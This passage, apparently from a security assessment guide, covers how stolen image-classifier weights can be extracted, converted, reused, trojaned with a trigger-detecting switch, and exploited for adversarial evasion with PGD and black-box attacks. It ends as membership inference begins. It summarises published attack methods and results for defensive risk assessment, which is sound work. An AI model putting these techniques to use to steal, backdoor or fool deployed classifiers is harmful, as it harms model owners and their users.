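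An owner who fine-tunes only the last layer of a public model may be especially exposed, because the attacker already has all the earlier layers and can calculate the last layer's inputs exactly. In the noise-free simulation, the last layer was also among the easiest to recover. These experiments did not test such a model, so the higher risk is an inference.

### Masking, shuffling and alternating weights

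Masking splits each value into random parts, so that no single part matches the attacker's prediction. Shuffling changes the order of the calculations between runs. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) states that such defences need changes to the hardware, firmware or compiler, which someone who buys finished chips usually can't make.

Kurian and colleagues offer an alternative for Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator. They train several versions of a layer's weights, and the device picks one at random for each run. Protecting the first two layers of an EfficientNet made it 3.17 times slower and reduced its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. They measured the benefit with a leakage score, where anything above 4.5 counts as detectable. In a small digit classifier with two versions per layer, the score fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer but only from 155 to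 152 in the first. The score doesn't show how many more traces an attacker would need, so an owner can't easily weigh the benefit against the slowdown.

Some defences randomly skip calculations, but *Double Strike* (2026) describes an attack that defeats them. Metal shielding protects against a distant antenna but not against someone who can open the case.

### A camera, a phone and a data centre

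A cheap camera is the most plausible target. An attacker can buy two, practise on one and measure the other for weeks. If the camera uses a slow microcontroller, its signals may be clear. The assessor should first check that the chip blocks direct reading of its memory, because otherwise an attacker could copy the weights without measuring any signals. If the chip does block it, recovery of the first layer is a realistic risk for a valuable classifier, and full recovery of a very small network is possible but unproven. The assessor should also find out whether the camera accepts image files through a port or test mode, because the attacker has to know the exact input values, which is much harder when the picture comes through the lens.

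None of these experiments attacked a phone, where it is usually easier to copy the decrypted model from memory, as Sun and colleagues did. Paying for side-channel protection on a phone is therefore worth considering only if secure hardware keeps the weights out of ordinary memory.

In a data centre, outsiders can't get near the chips with a probe, and an employee who could would find it easier to copy the file. Memory faults are the main concern there, especially if other customers run programs on the same GPU. The *GPUBreach* attack assumed that error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs flipped bits, was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rent out such GPUs with it off by default, since it can reduce speed by up to 10% and usable memory by 6%. Owners should turn it on, but *GPUThor* (2026) describes Rowhammer attacks on GPUs that have this protection. As of May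 2026, nobody had demonstrated such an attack on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type used in large AI systems. An owner who rents a workstation card should therefore ask for one that no other customer shares, and avoid running untrusted code on it.

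## Testing what the stolen file can do on its own

However the file was stolen, the thief can run the classifier, inspect how it works and adapt it to another job. Running it takes the least work, because the thief only has to supply pictures in the right format. Adapting it takes more, because training requires gradients, which the software that runs models on phones usually doesn't provide. The owner can estimate the likely loss better by trying all three on a copy of the release file than by relying on any published average.

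### Wrong settings make a good file look worthless

A classifier that receives its pictures in the wrong form usually still runs. It gives labels without any error message, and more of them are wrong. Suppose a tiny classifier separates tomatoes from blueberries by a picture's average colour:

s = 3 × red − blue

A positive score means tomato. The classifier expects colour values between −1 and 1. The tomato has a red value of 0.6 and a blue value of −0.6, and the blueberry has a red value of −0.4 and a blue value of 0.2.

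| How the thief prepares the picture | Tomato's score | Blueberry's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 2.4 | −1.4 | Both right |
| With red and blue swapped | −2.4 | 1.0 | Both wrong |
| With values rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 2.2 | 0.3 | Everything is a tomato |

Real classifiers also use shape and texture, so they lose less. *ML-EXray* (2021) ran well-known classifiers on phones and introduced one mistake at a time. The wrong colour order lowered accuracy by 7 to 19%, depending on the model, and the wrong pixel scale lowered it by up to 20%. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 21 to 39%, while a different resizing method changed it by only 1 to 3%. A thief who makes several mistakes at once would probably do worse.

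Small mistakes are the hardest to find. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) describes "silent errors" that leave most answers correct but make a few wrong. Its example is Inception-v3, a public classifier that takes as input the central 87.5% of each picture, resized to 299 by 299 pixels. The program must then subtract 127.5 from each pixel value and divide the result by 127.5. According to *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the crop changes accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5%.

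An assessor who tests the stolen file with the wrong preprocessing settings can easily underrate the theft. For example, a consultant who loads the file with the colours reversed might measure 60% accuracy where the owner claims 75%, and report that the file is of little use without the rest of the system. A thief who knows the advertised figure would keep trying other settings. The assessor should therefore measure accuracy with the owner's preprocessing code, and treat the missing settings as a delay for the thief.

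Using the wrong label order lowers measured accuracy even more, because a perfect network with a shuffled list of names scores close to chance. But the list is often easy to find. Huang and Chen (2022) point out in *Smart App Attack* that an attacker can take the label file from the same unpacked app as the model. Thresholds matter less, because the attacker can choose new ones by testing the classifier on labelled pictures. The attacker needs the owner's exact threshold only to predict the decisions of the owner's system, such as whether a face login will accept a particular photo.

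Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81% of the apps in their study contained models an attacker could use directly, because the models took ordinary inputs such as pictures and ran on common frameworks. One exception was a malware detector. Its developer left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features the model used as input. The researchers recovered the list from the running app.

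### Reusing a model without opening it

A thief can also skip the reconstruction and use the owner's app to run the model. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues tested this on 1,511 popular Android apps from September 2021 and succeeded with 1,250 (83%).

Their tool searches an app's code for the functions that start the model and pass it a picture. It works out the order of the calls and the values they need, then writes a script that makes the same calls with the attacker's picture. The tool took about a minute on average to write the script. The researchers installed each app on a phone, ran the script and compared its result with the app's normal output, counting even a small difference as a failure.

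"Reuse" in this test therefore meant controlling the complete app on a phone. The app did its own preprocessing, passed its own licence check and decrypted its own model where necessary. The result shows that someone could run the app in the cloud and let other people use its classifier for free, which is one of the attacks Ren and colleagues describe. It doesn't show that 83% of bare weight files would work on another machine, and the attacker gets no weights or gradients this way.

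The tool never has to read the model file, so hiding the file's contents gave limited protection. Reuse worked for 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models (45%) and 940 of the 1,025 with models in custom formats (92%). It worked for only about 68% of the apps with plainly readable models, so a readable file isn't necessarily the easiest to reuse in this way.

The 83% also covers only apps already known to work. The researchers had identified 2,207 candidates and removed those that crashed, had garbled code or offered no recognisable machine-learning service. As a share of all the candidates, the rate is 57%. The apps included document scanners and photo editors as well as classifiers. The tool also assumes that the developer hasn't heavily hardened the app against analysis.

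### Turning a phone model into one that can be trained

An attacker who wants to inspect a network's gradients or train it further needs a version that supports those operations. Zhou and colleagues collected 244 LiteRT models from Android apps and tried to convert them to PyTorch. Existing tools converted only 16, while the researchers' own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%).

Most of the obstacles came from changes that make a model run faster on a phone. For instance, PyTorch doesn't compute gradients for 8-bit integers, so REOM uses the scale and offset in the file to turn the weights back into fractional numbers. It also replaces operations that exist only in the phone format with combinations of standard ones.

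Operations that a developer had invented, or that newer software no longer supported, were harder to convert. For these, REOM looks for a standard operation with a similar name and tests whether the two give nearly the same output on 100 random inputs. This worked for 6 of the 24 models that had such operations, and the other 18 were the only models REOM failed to convert. Someone who worked out what a custom operation did could still write a replacement by hand, so using custom operations would not necessarily protect a model.

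A successful conversion doesn't guarantee an exact copy, so the researchers also compared the converted models' outputs with the originals'. Most differences were below a thousandth of the model's output range, although a few were much larger. Of the nine image classifiers they tested for accuracy, eight scored within half a percentage point of the original after conversion. The ninth, a classifier for cassava leaf disease, fell from 93.12% to 91.76%. Adversarial examples made with the converted models were also far more effective than those made with surrogate models.

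REOM works only on files that other software can translate into ONNX. That rules out compiled models, in which a compiler has turned the network into machine code for one type of processor. A compiled file no longer lists the network's layers, but it still contains the weights. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) recovered every parameter of five well-known image classifiers compiled for PC processors. It also recovered all of ResNet-18's parameters when the model was compiled with one compiler, and 99.37% when it was compiled with another.

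*NeuroDeX* extended this to the Arm processors used in phones. It uses a language model to recognise what each piece of machine code does, then runs the program on an arbitrary input and reads the weights from memory. The researchers tested 88 compiled programs without quantization. After they corrected some recognition errors, partly by hand, the rebuilt models gave almost exactly the same answers as the originals.

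Quantized programs were harder to rebuild. The rebuilt versions of eight such programs matched the original's label 72% of the time on average, and the worst matched only 26.4% of the time. The method needed 5,000 pictures to estimate the missing scales. Even a damaged set of weights was far more useful than the architecture alone. A network with the right architecture but random weights, given the same 5,000 pictures, matched the original's label at most 0.6% of the time.

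Scrambling the machine code could defeat *NeuroDeX*, but the compilers it targets have no built-in option for this, and scrambling may slow the classifier down.

### What inspection shows

In a model viewer, the first layer shows the input image size, and the last usually shows the number of classes. These details can be commercially sensitive when the file also includes the label names. For example, if a factory's classifier has eight outputs labelled with weld defects, a rival learns which defects the factory checks for.

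Inspection can also identify the public model that the owner started from. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, describe each layer by its name, shape and data type, then look for the longest series of layers that two models share in the same order. The similarity is

2 × matching layers / total layers in both models.

If a stolen model has 30 layers, a public one has 32, and 28 layers match, the similarity is 56/62, or 0.90. The researchers then subtract one model's parameters from the other's. A result of zero for a layer means the owner never changed it.

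They applied this to 267 models from Android apps. Of these, 182 were identical models from a Google toolkit. Among the remaining 85, 52 had a structure more than 80% similar to a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection, and 43 also shared a large part of their parameters with one. The 52 are 61% of the 85 models, but *Beyond the Model* repeats the percentage as if it applied to all 62,822 apps the researchers had searched.

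Finding the parent also shows how much of the file is the owner's own work. In an example from Huang and Chen, a developer fine-tunes MobileNetV2, a compact public classifier, by training only the new final layers. About 98.7% of the layers remain identical to the public ones. If the new part turns 1,280 features into eight class scores, it has 1,280 × 8 weights and eight biases, or 10,248 parameters. Anyone can download the rest for free. An owner should run this comparison before paying to protect the whole file, though the small part that differs may still be the result of years spent labelling pictures.

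White-box access also exposes the internal features, the values that each layer calculates for a picture. Face-recognition networks, for example, turn a photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for different photos of the same person. With the model and one photo of a user, an attacker can calculate the embedding that a login system would compare against.

The thief doesn't get a readable explanation of most decisions. The file contains no rule such as "reject any crack longer than two millimetres". Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) note in *DeepPayload* that a network can learn complicated conditions, such as the combination of teeth and eyes that suggests a cat, but that these are only implicit in its weights. Gradients can show which pixels most affected one answer, but not what they meant in combination. A thief who wants to know how the classifier treats cracks of different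 lengths will usually learn more by running it on pictures of cracks. Inspecting the file also doesn't reveal the instructions the owner gave the people who labelled the pictures.

### Adapting the classifier to another job

Fine-tuning a stolen classifier works like fine-tuning a public one. The thief replaces the last layer with one that has an output for each new class, then trains the model on labelled pictures of those classes.

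The thief also has to decide how many layers to freeze (leave unchanged). Huang and Chen explain that training only the new last layer suits a small dataset and a task similar to the original. With more pictures and a less similar task, training some of the earlier layers too usually works better. A thief with a model that detects scratches on car doors might need to retrain only the last layer to detect scratches on refrigerator doors. Sorting X-rays would require much more retraining, and the stolen weights might be no better than a free model's.

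The saving comes from features the stolen network has already learned. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later ones to the patterns that matter for the owner's products. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all of these from labelled examples. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason fine-tuning is popular where labelled data are scarce.

But a thief can also fine-tune a public model, at no legal risk. The thief therefore gains only the stolen model's advantage over the public one, which none of these studies measured. An owner can measure it by fine-tuning both the company's classifier and its public parent on a few hundred pictures from a related task, then comparing their accuracy on pictures that neither was trained on. Repeating this with more pictures shows how many the public model needs to match the classifier's accuracy. If it needs 5,000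 more, the theft saves a rival roughly the cost of collecting and labelling 5,000 pictures. If it needs no more, the owner has little to fear from adaptation, though a rival could still run the stolen classifier unchanged.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, which can make it harder to prove who owned the original.

### Putting a price on the copy

Sun and colleagues added up three development costs for an imagined face-recognition project and estimated that a thief could save $772,040.

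| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 750,000 pictures at $0.012 each | $9,000 |
| Engineers | Five people for one year at $145,000 each | $725,000 |
| Storage and computing | 305 gigabytes, and one rented GPU machine | $38,040 |

The computing cost covers running the machine day and night for a year. Salaries account for 94% of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on team size and project length. With two engineers working for six months, salaries would fall to $145,000. Sun and colleagues warn that these assumptions vary from case to case.

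Labelling looks cheap only because the estimate uses the lowest price on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The highest listed price, $0.84 per object, would raise the labelling cost to $630,000 and the total to nearly $1.4 million. Labels from doctors or experienced factory inspectors could cost even more. The estimate also leaves out the cost of taking the pictures, which is often the hardest part for a rival to repeat.

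Another measure is the licence fee a thief avoids. The researchers cite prices from Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software. An offline licence cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year, and a licence with online activation cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices. These prices, like the others, date from about 2020.

The owner can lose future income if customers leave for a cheaper copy or if the theft forces a price cut. None of the amounts above measures that loss, and the owner had already spent the development money before the theft. A supplier that expects to lose two customers, each paying $50,000 a year for three years, should count $300,000, less the cost of serving them. A company that uses its classifier only in its own factory might lose no sales at all, unless the copy helps a competitor make better products. Sun and colleagues write of losses in the millions of dollars, which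 is plausible for a large supplier, but they did not document a theft that caused such a loss.

### Tampered copies

A thief can also alter the classifier and try to get others to use the altered version. Li and colleagues showed how to alter a classifier without retraining it. They add a small second network that detects a trigger, such as a particular sticker, and a switch made from ordinary arithmetic operations. When the trigger is present, the switch replaces the classifier's answer with one the attacker chose; otherwise, it passes on the original answer.

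In photos collected from 30 people, the detector found 89.3% of the regular-shaped triggers, and 97.4% of its detections were correct. Adding the detector to five public classifiers lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and slowed them by less than two milliseconds, so a user would be unlikely to notice. One altered traffic-sign app read a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping".

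The researchers then tried the method on 116 Android apps and succeeded with 54, meaning that the app still ran normally after they replaced its model. They demonstrated the wrong answers in only a few apps. Of the 62 failures, 34 came from apps that resisted repackaging, for example by refusing to run if the developer's signature had changed. Most of the rest came from limits of the prototype, such as not recognizing some file formats.

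In all 54 cases, the researchers had changed the app package themselves. To reach a victim, an attacker who has the weights must also persuade people to install the altered app, intercept a model that the app downloads, or gain write access to the place where the phone stores the model. The attacker may not need the weights at all. *Beyond the Model* inserted code into the preprocessing step of 261 out of 320 apps without changing the models, but this attack also depended on users downloading the altered apps, probably from less careful app stores.

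The danger is greater if the thief took the file from the owner's build system or model registry. An account that can download the classifier from there may also be able to replace it. If the thief did so, the owner would sign the altered model and send it to every customer in the next update. The assessor should record who can write to each place on the list of copies, as well as who can read it.

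## Measuring how much the weights help someone fool the classifier

A customer can try to fool a classifier without stealing its weights, for example by submitting altered pictures until one gets the wrong label, or by preparing pictures on a similar model and hoping they also work on the owner's. A thief with the weight file can use it to calculate the alterations. The size of this advantage depends on how the owner trained the classifier and how visible the alterations can be without defeating the attacker's purpose.

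### Maximizing the loss within a pixel limit

An attacker who doesn't want people to notice a change can alter a picture only slightly. Researchers usually set a limit, ε, on how much each colour value may change. An ordinary picture file stores colour values in 255 equal steps, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255. A common limit for tests is 4/255.

Within the limit, the attacker looks for the altered picture x′ with the highest loss:

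maximize L(f(x′), y), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and f(x′) is the network's output for the altered picture. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack, which is usually harder, aims for one particular wrong label, such as a colleague's name in a face-login system.

The standard method for an attacker with the weights is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

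xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂xₜ)]

The sign is +1 for a colour value if raising it would raise the loss, and −1 if lowering it would. The step size is α. The projection, Π, moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Suppose a value starts at 0.500, the limit is 4/255 and each step is 1/255. Four steps upward take the value to about 0.516. A fifth step would exceed the limit, so the projection returns the value to 0.516.

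Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, on the thief's own machine. Ten steps are often enough. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports using the weights of ResNet-50, a well-known public classifier, to fool it on 99.6% of pictures, though with a generous limit of 16/255. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) shows that gradient attacks also work on a deployed classifier, which an Android service uses to detect sensitive pictures.

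### Why tiny changes add up

A classifier that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values as input. Suppose its score is a single weighted sum in which every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker may change each value by at most 1/255. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the effects add up, and the score moves by

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

With random signs, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is then proportional to the square root of the number of values:

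√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The two altered pictures would look the same to a person, but the one made with the gradient changes the score 388 times as much. This is why a classifier that handles ordinary camera noise well can still fail badly against an attacker who knows the weights. A real network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum when the changes are very small. PGD recalculates the gradient after each step because this approximation gets worse as the picture moves further from the original.

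### Fooling a classifier without its weights

A customer who sees scores could measure the gradient by brute force, using a method called forward differences. The customer queries the original picture once, then submits a copy for each colour value, with only that value slightly changed, and records how much the score changes. A single gradient takes 150,529 queries, so ten steps of PGD would take about 1.5 million.

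Practical attacks need far fewer queries because a rough direction is often good enough. In the weighted-sum example, an attacker who wants to lower the score could divide the colour values into 1,000 groups of about 150 and randomly change each value by +1/255 or −1/255. One query per group shows whether the score went down. If it went up, the attacker reverses every change in that group, which lowers the score by the same amount instead. After about 1,000 queries, the score has fallen by about 0.038 on average. That is 6.5% of what the exact gradient achieves, but 25 times the effect of random noise. A fall of that size changes the answer for any picture whose score was less than 0.038 above the threshold.

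Square Attack, introduced in 2019, applies a similar idea to real networks. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead,

lead = score of the correct class − highest other score.

The attack succeeds once the lead falls below zero. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still calls the attack a state-of-the-art method for attackers who can see scores.

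An attacker who sees only labels learns less from each query, because the label stays the same until the picture crosses the boundary between two classes. HopSkipJump, also from 2019, starts with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original. By repeatedly halving the distance, the attacker can locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance in ten queries. The attacker then submits many slightly altered copies of the borderline picture. Averaging the alterations that produce a wrong label with the reverse of those that don't gives a rough estimate of the gradient. The attacker takes a step in that direction, finds the boundary again and repeats the process.

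Newer methods have overtaken both. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 59 black-box attacks and found that MCG was the strongest when the attacker can see the classifier's scores, and CISA the strongest when the attacker sees only labels. It also found that methods use queries more efficiently when they get a first guess from a surrogate model, and that pictures far from the classifier's decision boundary take more queries.

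Label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (2024) reports that one such method, Triangle Attack, succeeds much more often than earlier ones within 1,000 queries. Because these queries are nearly identical pictures, the owner of a hosted service may notice them. An attacker with the weights can prepare the picture offline and submit it once. This advantage matters less for a classifier on a phone, where the classifier's owner doesn't see the queries.

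A transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker runs a gradient attack on a surrogate, which might be a public model or one trained on the API's answers, and submits the result to the real classifier. Success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Huang and colleagues tested this on ten classifiers from Android apps. Adversarial examples made on the public model the developer had started from worked 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those made on a randomly chosen model. They used only ten pictures per app, so the percentages are rough. Huang and Chen later more than doubled the success rate by fine-tuning the public model to resemble the target, and fooled the classifiers in 38 of 53 apps.

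### The same classifiers under four kinds of attack

Published success rates are hard to compare because studies use different models and limits. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reduces this problem by running 14 black-box attacks on the same classifiers, all with a limit of 4/255. The classifiers sort pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection. The paper compares the results with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, three of which use gradients.

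The table gives results for two classifiers, ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and Swin-L (197 million). Both had undergone adversarial training, a defence in which the owner trains the network on adversarial examples. The query counts are typical of each kind of attack, not the budgets used in this test.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Typical queries to the service | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on Swin-L |
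|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The weights | None | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | Scores | Hundreds to thousands | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Labels | About a thousand to tens of thousands | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Best of ten transfer attacks | A surrogate model | None | 2.92% | 1.14% |

An attacker with the weights was almost three times as likely to succeed as one who saw scores, and at least ten times as likely as one who saw only labels. More queries would probably not have closed the gap. Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the query budgets of two attacks that combine queries with surrogates, and both still did far worse on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one.

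The transfer figures probably underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve, because the surrogates in that test were ordinary models. With adversarially trained surrogates, the success rate of one transfer attack on Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, and that of an attack combining surrogates with queries rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Both rates remained well below AutoAttack's.

The weights add much less if the owner has not used adversarial training. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the best transfer attack succeeded about 90% of the time at the same limit without any queries or stolen weights, so the weights could add at most about ten percentage points. Keeping the weights secret may therefore do little to protect an undefended classifier from evasion.

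But the attacker in this experiment had unusually good surrogates, trained on the same public pictures and categories as the target. If a classifier is trained on a factory's own photographs, perhaps nobody outside the company has a similar surrogate, so stealing the weights could help an attacker much more, even if the classifier is undefended.

### Behind a jump from 10% to 89%

Zhou and colleagues tested classifiers more like the ones an assessor is likely to meet. They attacked nine models that run on phones, first using gradients from a converted copy of the model and then using a surrogate. They report in their summary that the success rate was 10.23% with the surrogate and 89.03% with the converted copy, which also needed alterations only a hundredth the size.

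Both figures come from an ImageNet classifier. The researchers measured the size of an alteration by its ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The table gives their PGD results for that classifier.

| ℓ2 limit | Success with the converted model | Success with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.03% | 4.56% |
| 0.1 | 96.14% | 5.62% |
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 10.23% |

The headline compares the surrogate's result at the loosest limit with the converted model's result at the tightest, which makes the difference in success look smaller than it is at equal limits. At a limit of 1.0 for both, the success rates are 10.23% for the surrogate and 99.65% for the converted model.

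The choice of classifier has the opposite effect. The ImageNet model was the easiest of the nine to fool at a limit of 0.01. On four others, which recognise fruit, skin cancer, sign language and plant diseases, the converted model succeeded less than 3% of the time at that limit. But at a limit of 1.0, the converted models succeeded at least 96% of the time on all nine classifiers, while the surrogates succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time.

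The surrogates might have done better with a stronger attack. The researchers took public models similar to the target, fine-tuned them on their own pictures, and attacked them with PGD and a close variant. Simple methods like these transfer poorly because they exploit details specific to the surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, images made with a simple iterative attack on ResNet-50 fooled the compact MobileNet-v2 33.6% of the time. The best method raised that to 98.6%. Against ViT, which has a very different architecture, the same change raised success from 7.5% to 90.6%.

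A weak baseline therefore probably explains a good part of the gap, but the studies do not show how much, because Wang and colleagues allowed much larger changes than Zhou and colleagues did. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 picture by Wang and colleagues' limit of 16/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 24. The limit of 4/255 used by Djilani and colleagues gives about 6. Zhou and colleagues allowed at most 1.0, and none of the three studies tested a strong transfer attack at a limit that small.

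The weights are probably most useful to an attacker who has to keep changes to the picture very small, for example because a person will also look at it. An attacker who can make larger changes, such as someone uploading banned pictures that only a machine will check, needs the weights less.

### How tests go wrong

A classifier can appear robust because the attack missed an adversarial example that exists. One cause is a masked gradient, which is zero or misleading even though changing the picture could change the label. Rounding masks the gradient because a rounded number stays the same under most tiny changes to the input, which makes its rate of change almost always zero.

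An overconfident network can produce a masked gradient too. With the cross-entropy loss, the rate at which the loss changes with the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 20 higher than the other. Then p is about two billionths below 1, and a program using 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, so PGD stops moving and the tester records a failed attack.

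A tester can avoid these traps by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when calculating gradients, and by attacking the lead directly instead of the cross-entropy loss. Attackers can do the same. They can also restore useful gradients by converting a quantized phone model, as Zhou and colleagues did.

Running Square Attack as well helps check the gradients that PGD relies on. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so if it fools the classifier more often than PGD does at the same limit, something is probably wrong with them. In the detailed comparison by Djilani and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled all seven classifiers far more often than Square Attack did, as expected when the gradients work properly.

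Even with sound gradients, PGD alone tends to overstate robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under 100-step PGD and under AutoAttack, both with a limit of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can also change which classifier looks better. One classifier was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%).

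Testers can also overstate an attack's success by counting pictures that the classifier gets wrong even when they are unaltered. Many weak attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues have a success rate of about 40% against one adversarially trained model, even when they rarely fool other models, most likely because that model mislabels almost that many unaltered pictures. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

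An alteration that works inside the tester's program may also disappear when someone saves the picture. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 0.01 allows at most six of them to change by one step of 1/255. PGD usually spreads its changes over the whole picture, so saving the result in an ordinary 8-bit file would round nearly all of them away. If Zhou and colleagues used that scale, their 89% success rate applies only to someone who can feed unrounded numbers straight into the model. Someone uploading an ordinary photo would need a larger change.

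Compression and resizing can remove small changes too, and printing adds colour shifts, blur and a different viewing angle. Djilani and colleagues cite an experiment in which black-box attacks became seven times less effective when the attacker did not know how the system preprocessed its images. Attacks designed to account for the preprocessing easily overcame the problem. A thief who has both the weight file and the app's preprocessing code can include that code in the gradient calculation, then average the gradient over many simulated blurs and angles. The owner should therefore test with saved files passed through the complete system, and give the simulated attacker the preprocessing code.

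To measure how much a theft would help an attacker, the owner can attack a few hundred pictures that the classifier labels correctly, with and without the weights, at the same limit. The test without the weights should include a strong transfer attack on the closest public model, since a capable outsider would probably try that first.

### What adversarial training achieves and what it costs

Adversarial training changes the weights themselves, so it still helps after a theft. Instead of minimizing the loss on the original pictures, the owner minimizes the loss on the worst alterations within the limit:

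minimize over w: average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here w is the network's weights and δ is the change to a picture. In practice, the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of pictures, then updates the weights using the altered pictures.

Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of all test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

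| Test pictures | Limit | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

In the ImageNet case, an attacker with the weights can make the classifier get about 21% of the images it would have classified correctly wrong. For an ordinary classifier, the figure would be close to 100%. The newest models on the ranking date from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

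The improvement comes with lower accuracy on normal pictures. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained models scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary models with the same architecture. The differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The most robust ImageNet model scored 12.2 points lower than the best ordinary classifier of any architecture. Bunzel notes that studies of robust models rarely report such comparisons, which makes it hard for a company to see how much accuracy it would give up.

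The extra everyday mistakes caused by adversarial training can easily outweigh its benefit to the owner. Suppose a factory classifier checks 10,000 parts a day and adversarial training lowers its accuracy by 8.5 points. It would make 850 more mistakes a day to guard against an attacker who may never appear. The case for adversarial training is stronger for a face-login system, because a single successful attack could do serious damage and people have an obvious reason to try. Even there, the owner would need to check how many more legitimate users the new model rejects.

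Training also takes longer. With ten steps of PGD per batch, the program calculates ten gradients for the pictures and one for the weights, roughly eleven times the work of ordinary training. Running the finished classifier takes no more computation than before if the architecture stays the same. The method is practical even for microcontrollers, according to the survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise.

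The protection covers only the kind of change used in training. A network trained against changes of 4/255 may still fail against larger ones, or against a sticker that alters a small area completely. The owner therefore cannot judge from robust accuracy at one limit how well the classifier would withstand every attack a thief could design.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues object that much of this research has little to do with real attacks. They argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems, and that security teams have reasonably put other work first. Without a stolen model or any knowledge of calculus, someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter might crop it, blur it or cover part of it, and try again if that fails. Zheng and colleagues likewise describe attacks with full access to the weights as easier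 but less realistic than black-box attacks.

If this is right, an owner who pays for adversarial training while a simple crop defeats the classifier has spent the money badly. The assessor should try such changes first, because they take almost no effort to test and any customer could use them.

The usual reply is that a security test should assume the attacker knows the weights, because the owner can't be sure they will stay secret and often can't tell if they have leaked. A test with the weights also covers attackers who know less, since anyone who has the model can run every query attack on it. And once one person has prepared a set of altered pictures, or a program that makes them, people with no technical skill can use it.

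The results of Djilani and colleagues mostly support the reply. Classifiers that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted black-box attacks better too, so an owner can use AutoAttack, the test with known weights, as a guide to both. The exception was a defence that combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It resisted AutoAttack best, yet seven of the black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with simple adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the ordinary network made it vulnerable to examples from ordinary surrogates. An owner choosing between two defences should therefore run both kinds of test.

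The two positions conflict less once the assessor knows where the classifier runs. If the file sits unprotected in a phone app, it is accurate to assume that an attacker has the weights, and testing without them would be hard to justify. If the classifier runs only on a well-guarded server, simple tricks and transfer attacks are more likely, and testing with the weights shows how much easier the classifier would be to fool after a break-in.

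## Measuring what the weights reveal about the training images

Evasion mainly harms the classifier's owner and users. The weights can also expose the people in the training pictures, who may never have used the service. A thief might try to find out whether a particular picture was in the training set (membership inference), generate a likeness of a person the classifier recognises (model inversion), or rebuild an actual training picture (reconstruction). Some of this is possible through the API, so the assessor needs to know how much more a thief can learn with the weights.

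### Telling training pictures from new ones

Training lowers the loss on the training pictures, so a classifier is usually more confident about a picture it has trained on than about a similar new one. The simplest membership attack computes the loss for a candidate picture and guesses that the picture was in the training set if the loss is low. This guess is often wrong for easy pictures, such as a sharp photo of a cat, because they get a low loss even if the classifier never trained on them.

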